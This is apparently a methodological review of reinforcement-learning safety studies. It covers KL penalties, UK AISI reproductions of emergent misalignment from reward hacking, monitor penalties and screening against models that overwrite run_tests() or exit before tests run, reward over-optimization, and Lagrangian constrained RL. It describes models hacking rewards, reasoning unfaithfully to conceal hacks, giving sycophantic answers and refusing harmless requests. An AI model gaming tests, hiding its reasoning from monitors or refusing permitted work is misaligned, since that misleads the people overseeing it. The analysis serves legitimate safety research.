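| Training | Program, 0.5B | Program, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
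|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Gradient regularization came out ahead everywhere, but the comparison with the KL penalty is not quite fair. The researchers took β = 0.05 from their earlier work without tuning it for these experiments. They didn't tune the strength of the gradient regularization either, but they tried two learning rates for it and kept the higher one, while the KL runs used the lower. The KL penalty might do better with similar tuning.

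Ackermann and colleagues' experiments on following general instructions are sounder, since they searched for a good strength for each method. A 3-billion-parameter model won 59.2% of comparisons with gradient regularization, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. They repeated the whole procedure three times for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and gradient regularization beat the KL penalty each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. They warn that gradient regularization could encourage reward hacking if the flat region it finds is a wrong one.

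### The UK AI Security Institute's reproduction

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack rewards in Anthropic's training environments also became misaligned in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) with open models. They used Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion, and trained the models on hard programming problems with three built-in hacks, such as exiting with a success code before the tests run.

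In the prompted setting, the instructions described the hacks and asked the model not to use them. The researchers trained with KL penalty coefficients (β) of 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and all four models learned to hack with most of these values. In a sweep on the larger Olmo model, a lower β made it learn faster.

The penalty also changed what the models wrote before they hacked. With β = 0.02, Olmo often reasoned about solving the problem honestly and then submitted a hack, whereas without the penalty it more often wrote about the hack. Golechha and colleagues call the first pattern unfaithful reasoning. At first, they had only a few pairs of runs to support its link to β.

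The same team's follow-up, UK AISI's *Preliminary investigation* (2026), found the difference in all three seeds of the larger Olmo model. In a single pair of runs with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, about 70% of the reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty and nearly 100% with it. The KL term made up only 2–3% of the loss. The researchers' favoured explanation is that these hacks work without any reasoning, so the reward does little to shape the reasoning, and the penalty pulls it back towards the reference model's tendency to try to solve the problem. Applying the penalty only to the final code roughly halved the unfaithfulness, which fits this explanation but doesn't account for the other half.

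The effect of β on misalignment is less clear. Among the prompted runs that Golechha and colleagues list as the most misaligned, the smaller Olmo model had an average misalignment score of 4.0% at β = 0 and 4.3% at 0.02. In the sweep on the larger model, one style of hint gave 8.6% at β = 0 and 4.4% at 0.1. In the follow-up, models that reasoned faithfully about their hacks showed about three times as much misalignment. One of these models also had high misalignment despite training with the KL penalty and a small penalty for unfaithful reasoning, so staying close to the reference model can't fully explain the low rates in the other KL runs. The researchers acknowledge that misalignment may also be harder to detect in a model that doesn't reveal its goals in its reasoning.

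These results complicate the comparison with the clean control, in which the hacks were disabled. In the prompted setting, the control used β = 0.02, while some of the hacking runs used 0 or 0.005. A hacking run at β = 0 differs from its control in both β and the availability of hacks, and either could have raised its misalignment. The smaller Olmo model's run at β = 0.02 matches its control on β, so that comparison is cleaner. Checkpoint selection also differs, because for most runs the researchers picked a checkpoint by hand just after hacking peaked, and a control that can't hack has no such peak.

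In a second setting, the researchers removed the hints and instead first trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the hacks. All of these runs used β = 0, so the KL penalty was the same on both sides of each comparison. Both Olmo models learned to hack, but the GPT-OSS models didn't. The two seeds of the smaller Olmo model scored 12.8% and 10.0% for misalignment, compared with 6.3% and 5.7% for the larger one. Yet the difference from the control was statistically clearer for the larger model, because the smaller model's control had also drifted slightly towards misalignment.

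This drift made reward hacking look less harmful than it would have against a steady control. But a steadier control wouldn't necessarily be right, because if ordinary training without a KL penalty causes some misalignment by itself, the control should include that misalignment. The researchers didn't test whether a penalty would have prevented the drift.

The low rates of misalignment may have little to do with β. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) trained Kimi K2.5 and the larger GPT-OSS model on a more diverse set of environments and also got reliable hacking without egregious misalignment.

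### A penalty in one run or in both

The GSM8K results show how large the error from a one-sided penalty could be. Suppose a researcher tests a safety method that does nothing, but adds a KL penalty to the intervention run only. The method would appear to raise accuracy by 54 points with the judge and the larger model, and to lower it by 8 points with the program and the smaller model. An adaptive penalty could cause a similar problem even if both runs have identical settings, because β may settle at different values in each. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes that the first work to apply human feedback to language models used a feedback controller to adjust β during training.

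Using the same fixed β in both runs removes this bias, but the result then holds only for that β. If a hack and an honest solution earn the same reward, the best policy under the KL penalty produces them in the same ratio as the reference model does. If a monitor lowers the hack's average reward by 0.1, the ratio of hacks to honest solutions falls by a factor of exp(0.1/β), which is a reduction of 18% at β = 0.5 and 99.3% at β = 0.02. Real runs don't reach the best policy, so these numbers are only a guide, but the same monitor could look almost useless at one β and highly effective at another.

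A shared penalty can also leave too little of the unwanted behaviour to study. Golechha and colleagues tested inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable, in the hope of keeping the hacking from spreading into wider misalignment. They trained with all six versions of the prompt at β = 0.02, and their results were less clear than Anthropic's. They remark that their later sweeps suggested more misalignment without the penalty. A null result at β = 0.02 may therefore be weak evidence against inoculation prompting, and repeating the experiment at β = 0 would show whether the penalty had hidden an effect.

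### Should a KL penalty be the default?

Developers disagree about whether to use a KL penalty. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 teams dropped it, while the Kimi K2 team kept it. UK AISI notes that nobody outside the leading closed labs knows what those labs do.

A KL penalty is most justified when the reward is easy to fool or the samples are stale. In the judge experiment, the larger model ended far below its starting accuracy when trained without a penalty, and adding one prevented this. The penalty may also help keep a model's reasoning readable, although the UK AISI results show that readable reasoning can be misleading.

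A KL penalty is hardest to justify when a program checks the answers and the samples come from a recent version of the model. In that setting, the penalty tends to lower scores, and it requires an extra pass through the reference model for every response. Many runs don't need it. *Lecture 10* shows a run of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with no KL penalty (β = 0) in which the reward kept climbing over about a million responses, while the distance from the reference model rose and then fluctuated. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward itself creates the pressure toward mode collapse. A KL penalty only opposes that pressure and needs careful tuning, so the paper proposes changing the objective instead.

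A KL penalty also doesn't guarantee protection against a flawed reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors in a reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are relatively common, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward under the penalty while being no more useful than the base model.

Setting β = 0 by default keeps the unwanted behaviour visible in a safety study, but this helps only if the control run stays stable without the KL penalty. If it doesn't, a small penalty in both runs is a reasonable compromise. The study then needs to report the KL estimator, where it is applied and any resets along with β, since each can determine whether the control stays stable.

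## A reward-hacking study whose interventions outperformed the control

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) were surprised to find, in *Steering RL Training*, that models trained with a safety intervention in a flawed programming environment solved more problems than models trained with the flaw removed. An intervention that only preserves capability should at best match this clean control. If it does better, either the intervention taught the model something extra or one group's score is misleading. Their larger 2026 study used ten seeds per condition instead of three and did not repeat the claim.

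### The 2025 result

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 200 GRPO steps on 992 LeetCode problems, in an earlier version of the programming environment described above. Each prompt in the flawed version named `run_tests()`, the test function that a response could overwrite. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its responses. In every run without an intervention, hacking emerged after about 80 to 100 steps, and the trained models hacked in about 79% of their test responses.

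They tested two ways of using a monitor. One was the penalty of 3.0 described earlier, and the other was screening, which drops flagged responses from the update. They tried both with five monitors: a perfect one that checked each solution against the real tests, two simulated ones with 90% and 70% accuracy, a probe that read the model's internal activations, and a language model judge.

With the perfect monitor, hacking stayed near zero under the penalty and reached 0.9% under screening. Both interventions beat the clean control on coding (p < 0.01). The researchers concluded that an intervention can stop reward hacking without reducing performance, and that even an imperfect monitor could match the control, since a perfect one exceeded it. The second conclusion depends heavily on the control's score. If the three control runs scored low by chance, a monitor would need to be more accurate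 than the study suggests to match the control.

The researchers suggested two explanations and called for further investigation. The control might have been doing something similar to hacking even without the flaw, such as defining test functions of its own, which would be hard to detect because the functions could have any name. Or hacking might go along with poor reasoning in general, so that discouraging hacking also improves reasoning.

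### Why a perfect penalty should only match the control

The rewards themselves give little reason to expect a gain. The table shows what the main kinds of response earn if the code compiles.

| Response | Clean environment | Flawed environment | Flawed environment with perfect penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong solution that passes its own tests | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
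| Other wrong solution | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The perfect penalty gives each response the same reward it would get in the clean environment, so GRPO would compute the same advantages for the same group of responses. The intervention run is therefore almost a second clean control.

The one small exception is a correct solution that overwrites the tests with faulty ones and then fails them. It earns 3.5 in the clean environment but only 0.5 in the flawed one, which puts the intervention at a disadvantage. The exception would disappear under the reward in *SimHack* (2026), which studies the same loophole but gives full reward to any response that passes either the real tests or the model's own.

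Only the prompts in the flawed environment mentioned `run_tests()`. The coding test used the same form of prompt as the control, which should also have favoured the control.

Screening changes the updates more than the penalty does, because a dropped response no longer counts towards the group's mean. But when hacks are rare, screening with a perfect monitor drops very few responses, so training should again be close to the clean control's.

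### What the significance test measured

The researchers tested each model on 113 problems, with ten responses per problem. For each problem, they separately averaged the 30 scores from the three seeds of an intervention and the 30 scores from the three control runs. They then applied a paired t-test to the 113 pairs of averages.

This test measures whether the three intervention models would also beat the three control models on other problems of the same kind. It doesn't measure whether three new control runs would score as low, because the averaging removes the differences between seeds before the test. If one control run went badly, it would lower the control's average on many problems at once, and the test would count each as separate evidence.

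Another analysis in the study gives a rough idea of how much runs varied. It treated each of the 30 monitored runs as one observation and found that screening led to 2.3 points better performance than penalties at the same monitor accuracy, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 4.3. For two groups of 15 runs, an interval this wide implies that runs varied around the trend with a standard deviation of about

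$$\frac{4.0}{2\times 2.05}\Big/\sqrt{\tfrac1{15}+\tfrac1{15}}\approx 2.7\ \text{points}$$

The clean controls may have varied less than the monitored runs, because some of the monitored runs hacked and the monitors were of different kinds. But if the standard deviation between runs is about 2.7 points, the difference between the averages of two sets of three equally good runs would have a standard deviation of 2.2 points by chance.

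To see how this affects the paired test, suppose the differences on individual problems have a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure). The test's standard error is then 10/√113, or 0.94 points, so a gap of 2.5 points gives p < 0.01. If the methods didn't really differ, a gap that large would appear in about 30% of studies instead of the intended 1%.

Adding test problems would make this worse. With 1,130 problems, a gap of less than 0.8 points would be significant, and about 73% of studies would find a significant gap by chance. The extra problems would measure these models more precisely but add no information about how the next training run would turn out.

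A test that treated each run as one observation would avoid the error, but it would have little power with three runs on each side. At a standard deviation of 2.7 points, the gap would have to be about 10 points to reach p < 0.01. With ten runs on each side, a gap of 3.4 points would be enough.

The penalty and screening were both compared with the same three control runs. If those runs happened to perform poorly, both interventions would look better, so the second significant result adds less support than it seems to.

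Cost probably limited the number of seeds. The project spent a total of $7,909 on computing, according to its Manifund funding page, *mitigating reward hacking through rl training interventions*. Ten seeds per condition would have raised the total to about $26,000.

### The larger study

The claim became weaker in later versions. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an ICLR 2026 workshop version, describes the best interventions as "comparable" to the clean control and lists variability across training runs as a challenge. It also adds the medical environment, so the new wording may reflect those results as well as a reassessment of the original ones.

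For the November 2026 paper, Wong and colleagues doubled the length of the programming runs to 400 steps, used ten seeds and enlarged the test set. They kept the training settings fixed across all runs, which makes a badly tuned control less likely. A response dropped in screening no longer contributes to the reward part of the update, but the KL penalty still applies to it, so that the total penalty stays comparable with that of other runs.

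| | 2025 study | November 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds per condition | 3 | 10 |
| Training steps (programming) | 200 | 400 |
| Test problems (programming) | 113 | 238 |
| Perfect monitor with penalty | Beat the clean control | No claim of beating the clean control |
| Perfect monitor with screening | 0.9% hacking; beat the clean control | Hacking broke out in 4 of 10 runs |
| Overall conclusion | Stopping hacking without losing performance is possible | No intervention fully stopped hacking without affecting performance |

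Wong and colleagues still report that more accurate simulated monitors lead to better performance, but they no longer claim that a perfect monitor leads to better performance than the clean environment. Their overall conclusion suggests that this advantage did not persist, but they may have been thinking mainly of realistic monitors, which have no access to the right answers.

The realistic monitors did much worse than the clean control. With the standard judge, the model solved 12.7% of the test problems after training, only slightly more than before. A more capable judge raised this to 19.4%.

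One result in the medical environment seems to contradict the overall conclusion. The best judge reduced the rate of sycophantic answers to that of the clean control with no effect on performance. But Wong and colleagues calculated the change in performance against the *unmitigated* control, so performance may still be lower than the clean control's.

Screening with a perfect monitor is the clearest example of a changed result. The monitor flagged a response only if it overwrote the tests and its solution was wrong. Correct solutions that overwrote the tests stayed in the batch and earned the full reward, so training could still reinforce overwriting. Attempts to overwrite the tests were already increasing in the 2025 runs, although few became full hacks. In the 2026 study, hacking emerged in four of ten runs.

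If each run has a 40% chance of hacking, three runs will all avoid it 22% of the time, so the earlier success could have been luck. The 2025 runs were also half as long, and some might have hacked if they had continued.

### Simulated monitors and random penalties

The 2026 study added a simulated monitor with 50% accuracy to those with 90% and 70%. The researchers made all of them by flipping the perfect monitor's labels at random, so the monitors' mistakes had no pattern the model could learn.

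The table shows the average reward for each kind of response with a penalty of 3.0. The last column gives the average for an honest attempt if the model solves 35% of problems, roughly its success rate when hacking started.

| Monitor accuracy | Correct solution | Hack | Wrong answer | Honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.55 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 70% | 2.6 | 1.4 | −0.4 | 0.65 |
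| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.05 |

An honest attempt earns more on average than a hack at 90% accuracy, the same at about 82%, and less at 70%. Wong and colleagues found that performance after training was consistent with these expected rewards.

A monitor with 50% accuracy flags responses at random. It lowers every reward by 1.5 on average, which leaves the average differences between responses unchanged, so it adds noise but no information about hacking. This makes it a kind of placebo, because if random penalties improved training by themselves, for example by keeping the responses in a group from all earning the same reward, this monitor should produce some of the improvement too.

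The results provide little support for that idea, since performance improved as monitors became more accurate. The 2025 study found the same pattern, with correlations of 0.75 for penalties and 0.83 for screening. But inaccurate monitors also let more hacking through, which lowers performance and could hide a benefit from the noise. Testing random penalties in the clean environment would separate the two effects.

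### The runs that degenerated

Twelve of the 670 runs in the 2026 study degenerated, which shows that control runs can fail in this environment. In those 12 runs, the share of correct answers fell below the threshold of about 6% without any hacking, rewards fell to almost the same low value for every response, and entropy collapsed.

Most of these failures began with a monitor that penalized nearly everything. Suppose the model gives three wrong answers to a hard problem and one empty response. If the monitor flags the wrong answers, each earns 0.5 − 3.0 = −2.5, while the empty response earns 0. GRPO then gives the empty response an advantage of +1.73. Once all responses are empty, they all earn the same reward, so the model gets no training signal to return to solving problems.

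The failures were concentrated in a few conditions. With a penalty proportional to the monitor's score and twice the usual weight, 40% of the runs degenerated. The study's average failure rate of 1.8% is therefore a poor guide to the risk in any one comparison.

The other two failures, including the clean control whose responses grew to the length limit, came from rewards that gave partial credit. Wong and colleagues suspect that, on some hard problems, long broken responses received higher advantages than partly correct ones. GRPO may have contributed because it averages the update over a response's tokens, so a bad response of 1,500 tokens is penalized only a fifth as much per token as an equally bad one of 300.

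None of the ten clean controls with the standard reward degenerated. This makes a complete collapse a less likely explanation for the 2025 result, because the 2025 runs used the same learning rate and batch size and were only half as long. A collapse is still possible, since zero failures in ten runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%. The threshold also catches only severe failures. A control that fell from 12% to 8% would have lost a third of its ability without counting as degenerated.

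Wong and colleagues count degenerated runs as hacking, because they regard most of them as a way of avoiding the monitor's penalty. This prevents a broken model from making an intervention look successful, since a model that writes only empty responses never cheats. But the reported hacking rate then combines two different failures. In the condition where 40% of runs degenerated, the rate would be at least 40% even if no model had ever overwritten a test. The effect on the study as a whole is small, at most 1.8 points. Applied literally, the rule would also count the failed clean control as hacking, although its environment had nothing to hack.

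### Attempts by readers to reproduce the environment

Two readers tried the 2025 environment and described different results in the comments on *Steering RL Training*. One said it worked but, to save time, had trained partly on responses from a model that already hacked, up to step 70. That run shows that the environment rewards hacking, but it's weaker evidence that a model discovers the hack unaided. Michael Clark, who used the code, also wrote on Manifund that it replicates.

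The other reader ran the version without an intervention and saw almost no hacking. Wong offered to help find the cause. In the 2026 study, the model hacked in every unmonitored run on the standard problems, so a difference in software or settings seems more likely than an unlucky seed.

Neither reader reported comparing a perfect monitor with the clean control. Their attempts are relevant to whether hacking emerges, but they don't test the 2025 performance gain.

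### Possible explanations for the gain

The rewards were similar and the statistical test was weak, so it is reasonable to suspect that the 2025 result came from an unstable control that scored low, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

Ordinary variation between seeds is the simplest explanation. The three control runs could all have been healthy and still have scored a little below what the same settings usually produce. Unusually good intervention runs could also have created the gap, but that would require lucky runs for both the penalty and screening, whereas a low control would explain both results.

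Damage from hacking, one of the three causes of a low control score described earlier, can't apply to a clean environment. Fragile settings are a possible cause, but they would explain the gain only if the interventions made training steadier. A perfect penalty hardly changes the rewards, so it's difficult to see how it would steady training.

The extra sentence in the prompt might have had a real effect. Telling a model that a function will test its code may lead it to write more careful code, and some of that care could persist when the sentence is absent. Researchers could check this by adding the sentence to the control's prompts while protecting the real test function from being overwritten.

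The 2026 study offers some evidence that the control was not writing its own tests. Wong and colleagues used a language model to find recurring features in the responses. Test cases printed with labels such as "Example 1" appeared in 4.8% of the hacks from unmonitored runs and 0.0% of the responses from clean controls. Comments about the test function appeared in 37.4% of those hacks and 0.5% of those responses. Widespread test-writing in the clean controls is therefore unlikely, but these features don't cover every form the behaviour could take, and the responses came from different runs than the 2025 ones.

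A different problem with the idea that discouraging hacks improves reasoning is that the 2025 penalty runs had few or no hacks, so the penalty rarely applied. When it did apply, the hack received the same reward as any other wrong answer that compiled.

Training length could also matter. If the control was still improving after 200 steps, the intervention may only have learned faster, and the gap might have closed later. Wong and colleagues found that extending runs from 400 to 800 steps made almost no difference on an easier set of problems, but this doesn't show that the runs had stopped improving by step 200.

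The November 2026 study changed the number of seeds, the length of training and the test problems together, so its results don't show which explanation is right. Rerunning the perfect-monitor penalty and the clean control with ten seeds under the original 2025 settings would show whether the gain was more than chance. An easier first step would be to list the scores of the three original control runs separately, to see whether one was far below the others.

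## Safety comparisons in which the control declined or was weakly tuned

The 2025 programming result is hard to interpret because nobody has shown whether its control runs were healthy. The control's tuning and behaviour are easier to examine in three other areas of safety research: training on human preferences, reinforcement learning under a safety limit, and safety training of reasoning models. The control in these areas is often an older safety method, so a weak control exaggerates how much the new method improves on it.

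### Reward over-optimization

When no program can check a model's answers, developers train a reward model on human judgements of which of two responses is better, and use its scores as the reward. These scores only approximate what people want. Early in training, responses with higher scores are usually better. Later, the model learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates, and quality falls while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this form of reward hacking reward over-optimization. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied how over-optimization changes with the size of the reward model.

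A control run with an ordinary reward model tends to decline if it trains for long enough, and an intervention that prevents the decline has a real advantage. The size of that advantage depends on when training stops and whether the control had a KL penalty.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, test two interventions. InfoRM is a reward model that first compresses each response into 128 or 256 numbers. Its training favours compressed versions that predict human preferences and carry little other information, such as the response's length. The second intervention, IBL, is a penalty on responses whose compressed version is unusual. It uses the Mahalanobis distance

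$$D(x)=\sqrt{(h(x)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu)}$$

where $h(x)$ is the compressed response, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of compressed responses from the model before reinforcement learning. A deviation counts for more in a direction in which ordinary responses hardly vary. Training then maximizes $r(x)-\gamma D(x)$, the reward minus the weighted distance. Miao and colleagues chose this penalty because the responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacks lay far from the ordinary ones.

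One study used PPO to train four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared the finished models' responses in pairs, and each pair was judged twice, with the order swapped. The plain control, which had a standard reward model and no KL penalty, improved at first but got markedly worse late in training.

Reward hacking probably caused the control's decline. GPT-4 labelled a response as a hack if it was very repetitive, drifted off the subject or refused a harmless request. A diverging policy can also become repetitive, but the published examples are fluent answers that ramble or are needlessly cautious. Plotting the reward model's score beside GPT-4's verdicts would be a further check, since a diverging run would usually lose reward as well as quality.

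A second control added a KL penalty. The researchers chose its coefficient from eight values between 0.0001 and 1, more than the three they list for IBL. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the new methods on the Anthropic-Harmless test prompts, counting each tie as half a win.

| Model | InfoRM against plain control | InfoRM against KL control | InfoRM and IBL against plain control | InfoRM and IBL against KL control |
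|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 78% | 53% | 80% | 63% |
| Mistral-7B | 80% | 52% | 86% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82% | 46% | 86% | 53% |
| Llama3-8B | 81% | 49% | 84% | 62% |

On harmlessness, InfoRM by itself easily beat the plain control but was about even with the KL control, and slightly behind it on two models. A tuned KL penalty could therefore provide most of InfoRM's lead over the plain control. On the Anthropic-Helpful prompts, the KL penalty made the control weaker for both Llama models. With Llama3-8B, InfoRM's win rate was 60% against the plain control and 76% against the KL control. Reporting only one of the two controls would have been misleading on one set of prompts or the other.

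These comparisons change the reward model and the penalty together. Miao and colleagues also compared InfoRM with IBL against InfoRM with a KL penalty, which isolates the effect of the penalty. IBL won 52–53% of the time on the harmlessness prompts and 67–73% on the helpfulness prompts. Its main advantage over a KL penalty is therefore that it lets the model become more helpful.

An even simpler control is a plain run stopped before it declines. The researchers stopped one when the share of unusual responses rose, and with Llama2-7B it did better than the KL control on two sets of general and helpfulness prompts. Their stopping rule relies on InfoRM's compressed responses, but regular checks by a judge such as GPT-4 could serve the same purpose. They did not test the stopped run on the harmlessness prompts, where hacking was more common.

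The late decline of the plain control is well established, since it appeared in all four models. InfoRM with IBL also beat both controls on every model. However, the tables don't report variation between seeds. Chance is unlikely to explain win rates of 80–86%, but it could explain the 53% against the KL control on Qwen2.5-7B. Repeating the harmlessness comparison with several seeds and an early-stopped control would show how much the new methods add to careful use of the old ones.

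### SAFE and its PPO control

Miao and colleagues treat stability as a way to prevent reward hacking, whereas *SAFE* (Maity, 2026) presents it as the main result. SAFE modifies PPO by training two models to predict the reward and giving more weight to the lower prediction, so that a single overestimate has less influence on the update. It also applies a KL penalty only when the policy has moved beyond a threshold, and strengthens the penalty when entropy is low. With the published settings, the penalty is 3.5 times as strong at an entropy of 0.5 as at 2.0. The threshold loosens when the reward is improving quickly and tightens when progress stalls.

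Maity trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with SAFE and with standard PPO for 2,000 steps each.

| | PPO | SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward over training | 0.689 | 0.725 |
| Average reward, last 50 steps | 0.726 | 0.729 |
| Highest reward | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| Reward drops of more than 20% | 2 | 0 |
| Spikes in the value loss | 28 | 435 |

SAFE's headline gain of 5% is in the average over all of training, which includes PPO's two crashes and slower start, although PPO recovered from both. Over the last 50 steps, SAFE was ahead by only 0.4%. A developer who keeps the final model would gain very little from SAFE in this experiment, but one who has to restart crashed runs might gain more.

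Maity describes no separate tuning of the PPO control. Both methods used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and the same batch size, but SAFE has more than eight additional settings, which Maity adjusted by hand. PPO might have avoided the crashes with a lower learning rate or a different KL coefficient, but the study includes no such runs.

The statistical test can't resolve this question either, for much the same reason as in the 2025 programming study. It treats each training step as separate evidence and gives p < 10⁻⁷⁵, but the paper doesn't report the number of seeds, and the results appear to come from one run of each method.

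SAFE was less stable than PPO by value loss, which measures how badly the added models predict the reward. An earlier version of SAFE, with a simpler KL penalty, had 1,256 spikes in the value loss, two reward crashes (the same number as PPO) and a lower average reward of 0.672. In another preliminary run, which combined the paired prediction models with a standard KL penalty, the reward fell from 0.71 to 0.41 within 150 steps. Adding stabilizers can therefore introduce new instability, and the paper does not test each part of SAFE separately.

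The experiment also provides little evidence about safety. The same reward model trained and scored the policy, so a policy that had learned to exploit the model's flaws would still score well. Maity calls SAFE's resistance to reward hacking a hypothesis. The study does establish that SAFE's reward was steadier than PPO's in this setup. To show that SAFE is better than well-tuned PPO, researchers would need several seeds, a search over PPO's learning rate and KL coefficient, and a separate judge of response quality.

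### Lagrangian methods under a safety limit

In constrained reinforcement learning, an agent receives a reward for its task and a separate cost for unsafe acts. A simulated robot might earn reward for reaching a goal and incur a cost each time it enters a dangerous area. The agent should earn as much reward as it can while its average cost stays below a limit $d$. Lagrangian methods turn this into an ordinary training problem by subtracting a penalty:

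$$J_R-\lambda\,(J_C-d),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d)\big)$$

Here $J_R$ is the expected reward, $J_C$ is the expected cost, and $\lambda$ is the multiplier that sets the penalty for unsafe acts. The multiplier rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below, and the step size $\eta$ controls how quickly it changes.

Researchers often use Lagrangian methods as controls for newer algorithms such as Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which tries to keep every update within the cost limit. In 2019, OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated robot tasks, reversed an earlier result that had favoured CPO. OpenAI called the Lagrangian methods "surprisingly better than CPO". Across 18 tasks, PPO with a Lagrangian penalty removed 97% of the excess cost of unconstrained PPO and kept 24% of its reward, while CPO removed 41% of the excess cost and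 kept 78% of the reward. The Lagrangian method came out ahead because the researchers ranked any agent that broke the limit below any agent that stayed within it.

This reversal doesn't prove that the Lagrangian control in the earlier work was badly tuned. The new tasks were probably harder, and the researchers left out a learned predictor of failures that the original CPO experiments had used. They tuned each type of algorithm by hand, ran three seeds, and warned that the results might not show any method at its best. They probably didn't neglect CPO, since Joshua Achiam, who had introduced it, was one of them. Running an equally large hyperparameter search for both methods on both sets of tasks would show whether the tasks or the tuning changed the ranking.

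*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses control theory to explain a documented instability in Lagrangian methods. The multiplier adds up past violations, so it keeps rising while the cost is above the limit and peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. The high multiplier then pushes the cost well below the limit, the multiplier falls, and the agent becomes unsafe again.

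A simplified model shows why the swings can persist. Let $c$ be the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, and suppose it falls at a rate proportional to how far $\lambda$ is above the value $\lambda^*$ that would hold the cost steady:

$$\frac{dc}{dt}=-k(\lambda-\lambda^*),\qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt}=\eta c\quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d^2c}{dt^2}=-k\eta\,c$$

This is the equation of a spring without friction, so the cost swings around the limit forever. If the multiplier also includes a term $Kc$ that responds to the current violation, the equation becomes

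$$\frac{d^2c}{dt^2}=-k\eta\,c-kK\frac{dc}{dt}$$

The new term damps the swings until they die out. The training problem can also provide some damping, so even the plain method may settle eventually. Stooke and colleagues add this term and another that responds to how quickly the cost is changing. Engineers call the combination a PID controller, and SAFE also uses one to adjust its KL threshold. On a task with a four-legged robot, the cost oscillated throughout training with the standard multiplier, while the PID version damped the swings and kept to the limit.

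An oscillating control is difficult to score fairly because its result depends on when training stops. The agent is too cautious and earns little reward when the multiplier is high, but earns more and breaks the limit when it is low. A new method could beat either checkpoint without being better than a Lagrangian method that had settled.

Tuning has a large effect too. According to the *Lagrangian Methods* documentation for OmniSafe, a widely used software library, a high starting value or step size for the multiplier can lead to low reward, while low ones can lead to violations. To see how much this matters, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, held the multiplier fixed during training and tried 25 values between 0.1 and 10 on eight tasks, with ten seeds. For each value, they averaged reward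 and cost over the last 5% of training, which reduces the influence of any one checkpoint. Plotting these averages shows roughly the best reward the algorithm can reach at each level of cost.

They then compared the standard multiplier update, the PID version and the best fixed multiplier, at two cost limits per task. Neither automatic update was consistently better. The ranking depended on the task and the limit, because a small reduction in cost requires giving up a lot of reward at some limits and almost none at others. A researcher who tests a new method against one Lagrangian control at one limit could therefore reach a different conclusion at another limit, even if every run trains normally.

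Newer methods still aim to fix the instability, although researchers explain it differently. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* attributes it to a non-convex objective, which can have many separate peaks and valleys. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the swings get worse when a neural network sets a different multiplier for each situation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. The standard and PID updates are special cases of this controller, so with enough tuning it should at least match both. A fair comparison therefore has to tune the simpler updates just as thoroughly.

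It is well established that Lagrangian controls can oscillate and that their results depend on tuning, but this doesn't show whether a particular new method outperforms them for these reasons. Fixed multipliers like those in Spoor and colleagues' study would make a stronger control because they can't oscillate. They also require a lot of compute, since testing 25 values with ten seeds each takes 250 runs per task.

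### Was the supervised control in "Beyond SFT" weak?

Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, often comply with harmful requests that ordinary chat models refuse. A common remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate examples of safe reasoning. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compares SFT with reinforcement learning, in which a reward model scores the model's own responses. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning makes models safer and preserves their reasoning, while SFT often damages it.

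They fine-tuned two models on three published sets of safe examples (STAR-1, SafeChain and R2D-R1). For reinforcement learning, they used the STAR-1 prompts without the example answers. In the table, safety is the score on AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses harmful requests. Reasoning is the average of the four reported mathematics and science scores.

| Training | DeepSeek 7B: safety | DeepSeek 7B: reasoning | Qwen3-8B: safety | Qwen3-8B: reasoning |
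|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.26 | 54.5 | 0.40 | 67.7 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.41 | 50.6 | 0.43 | 59.9 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.25 | 52.7 | 0.29 | 64.7 |
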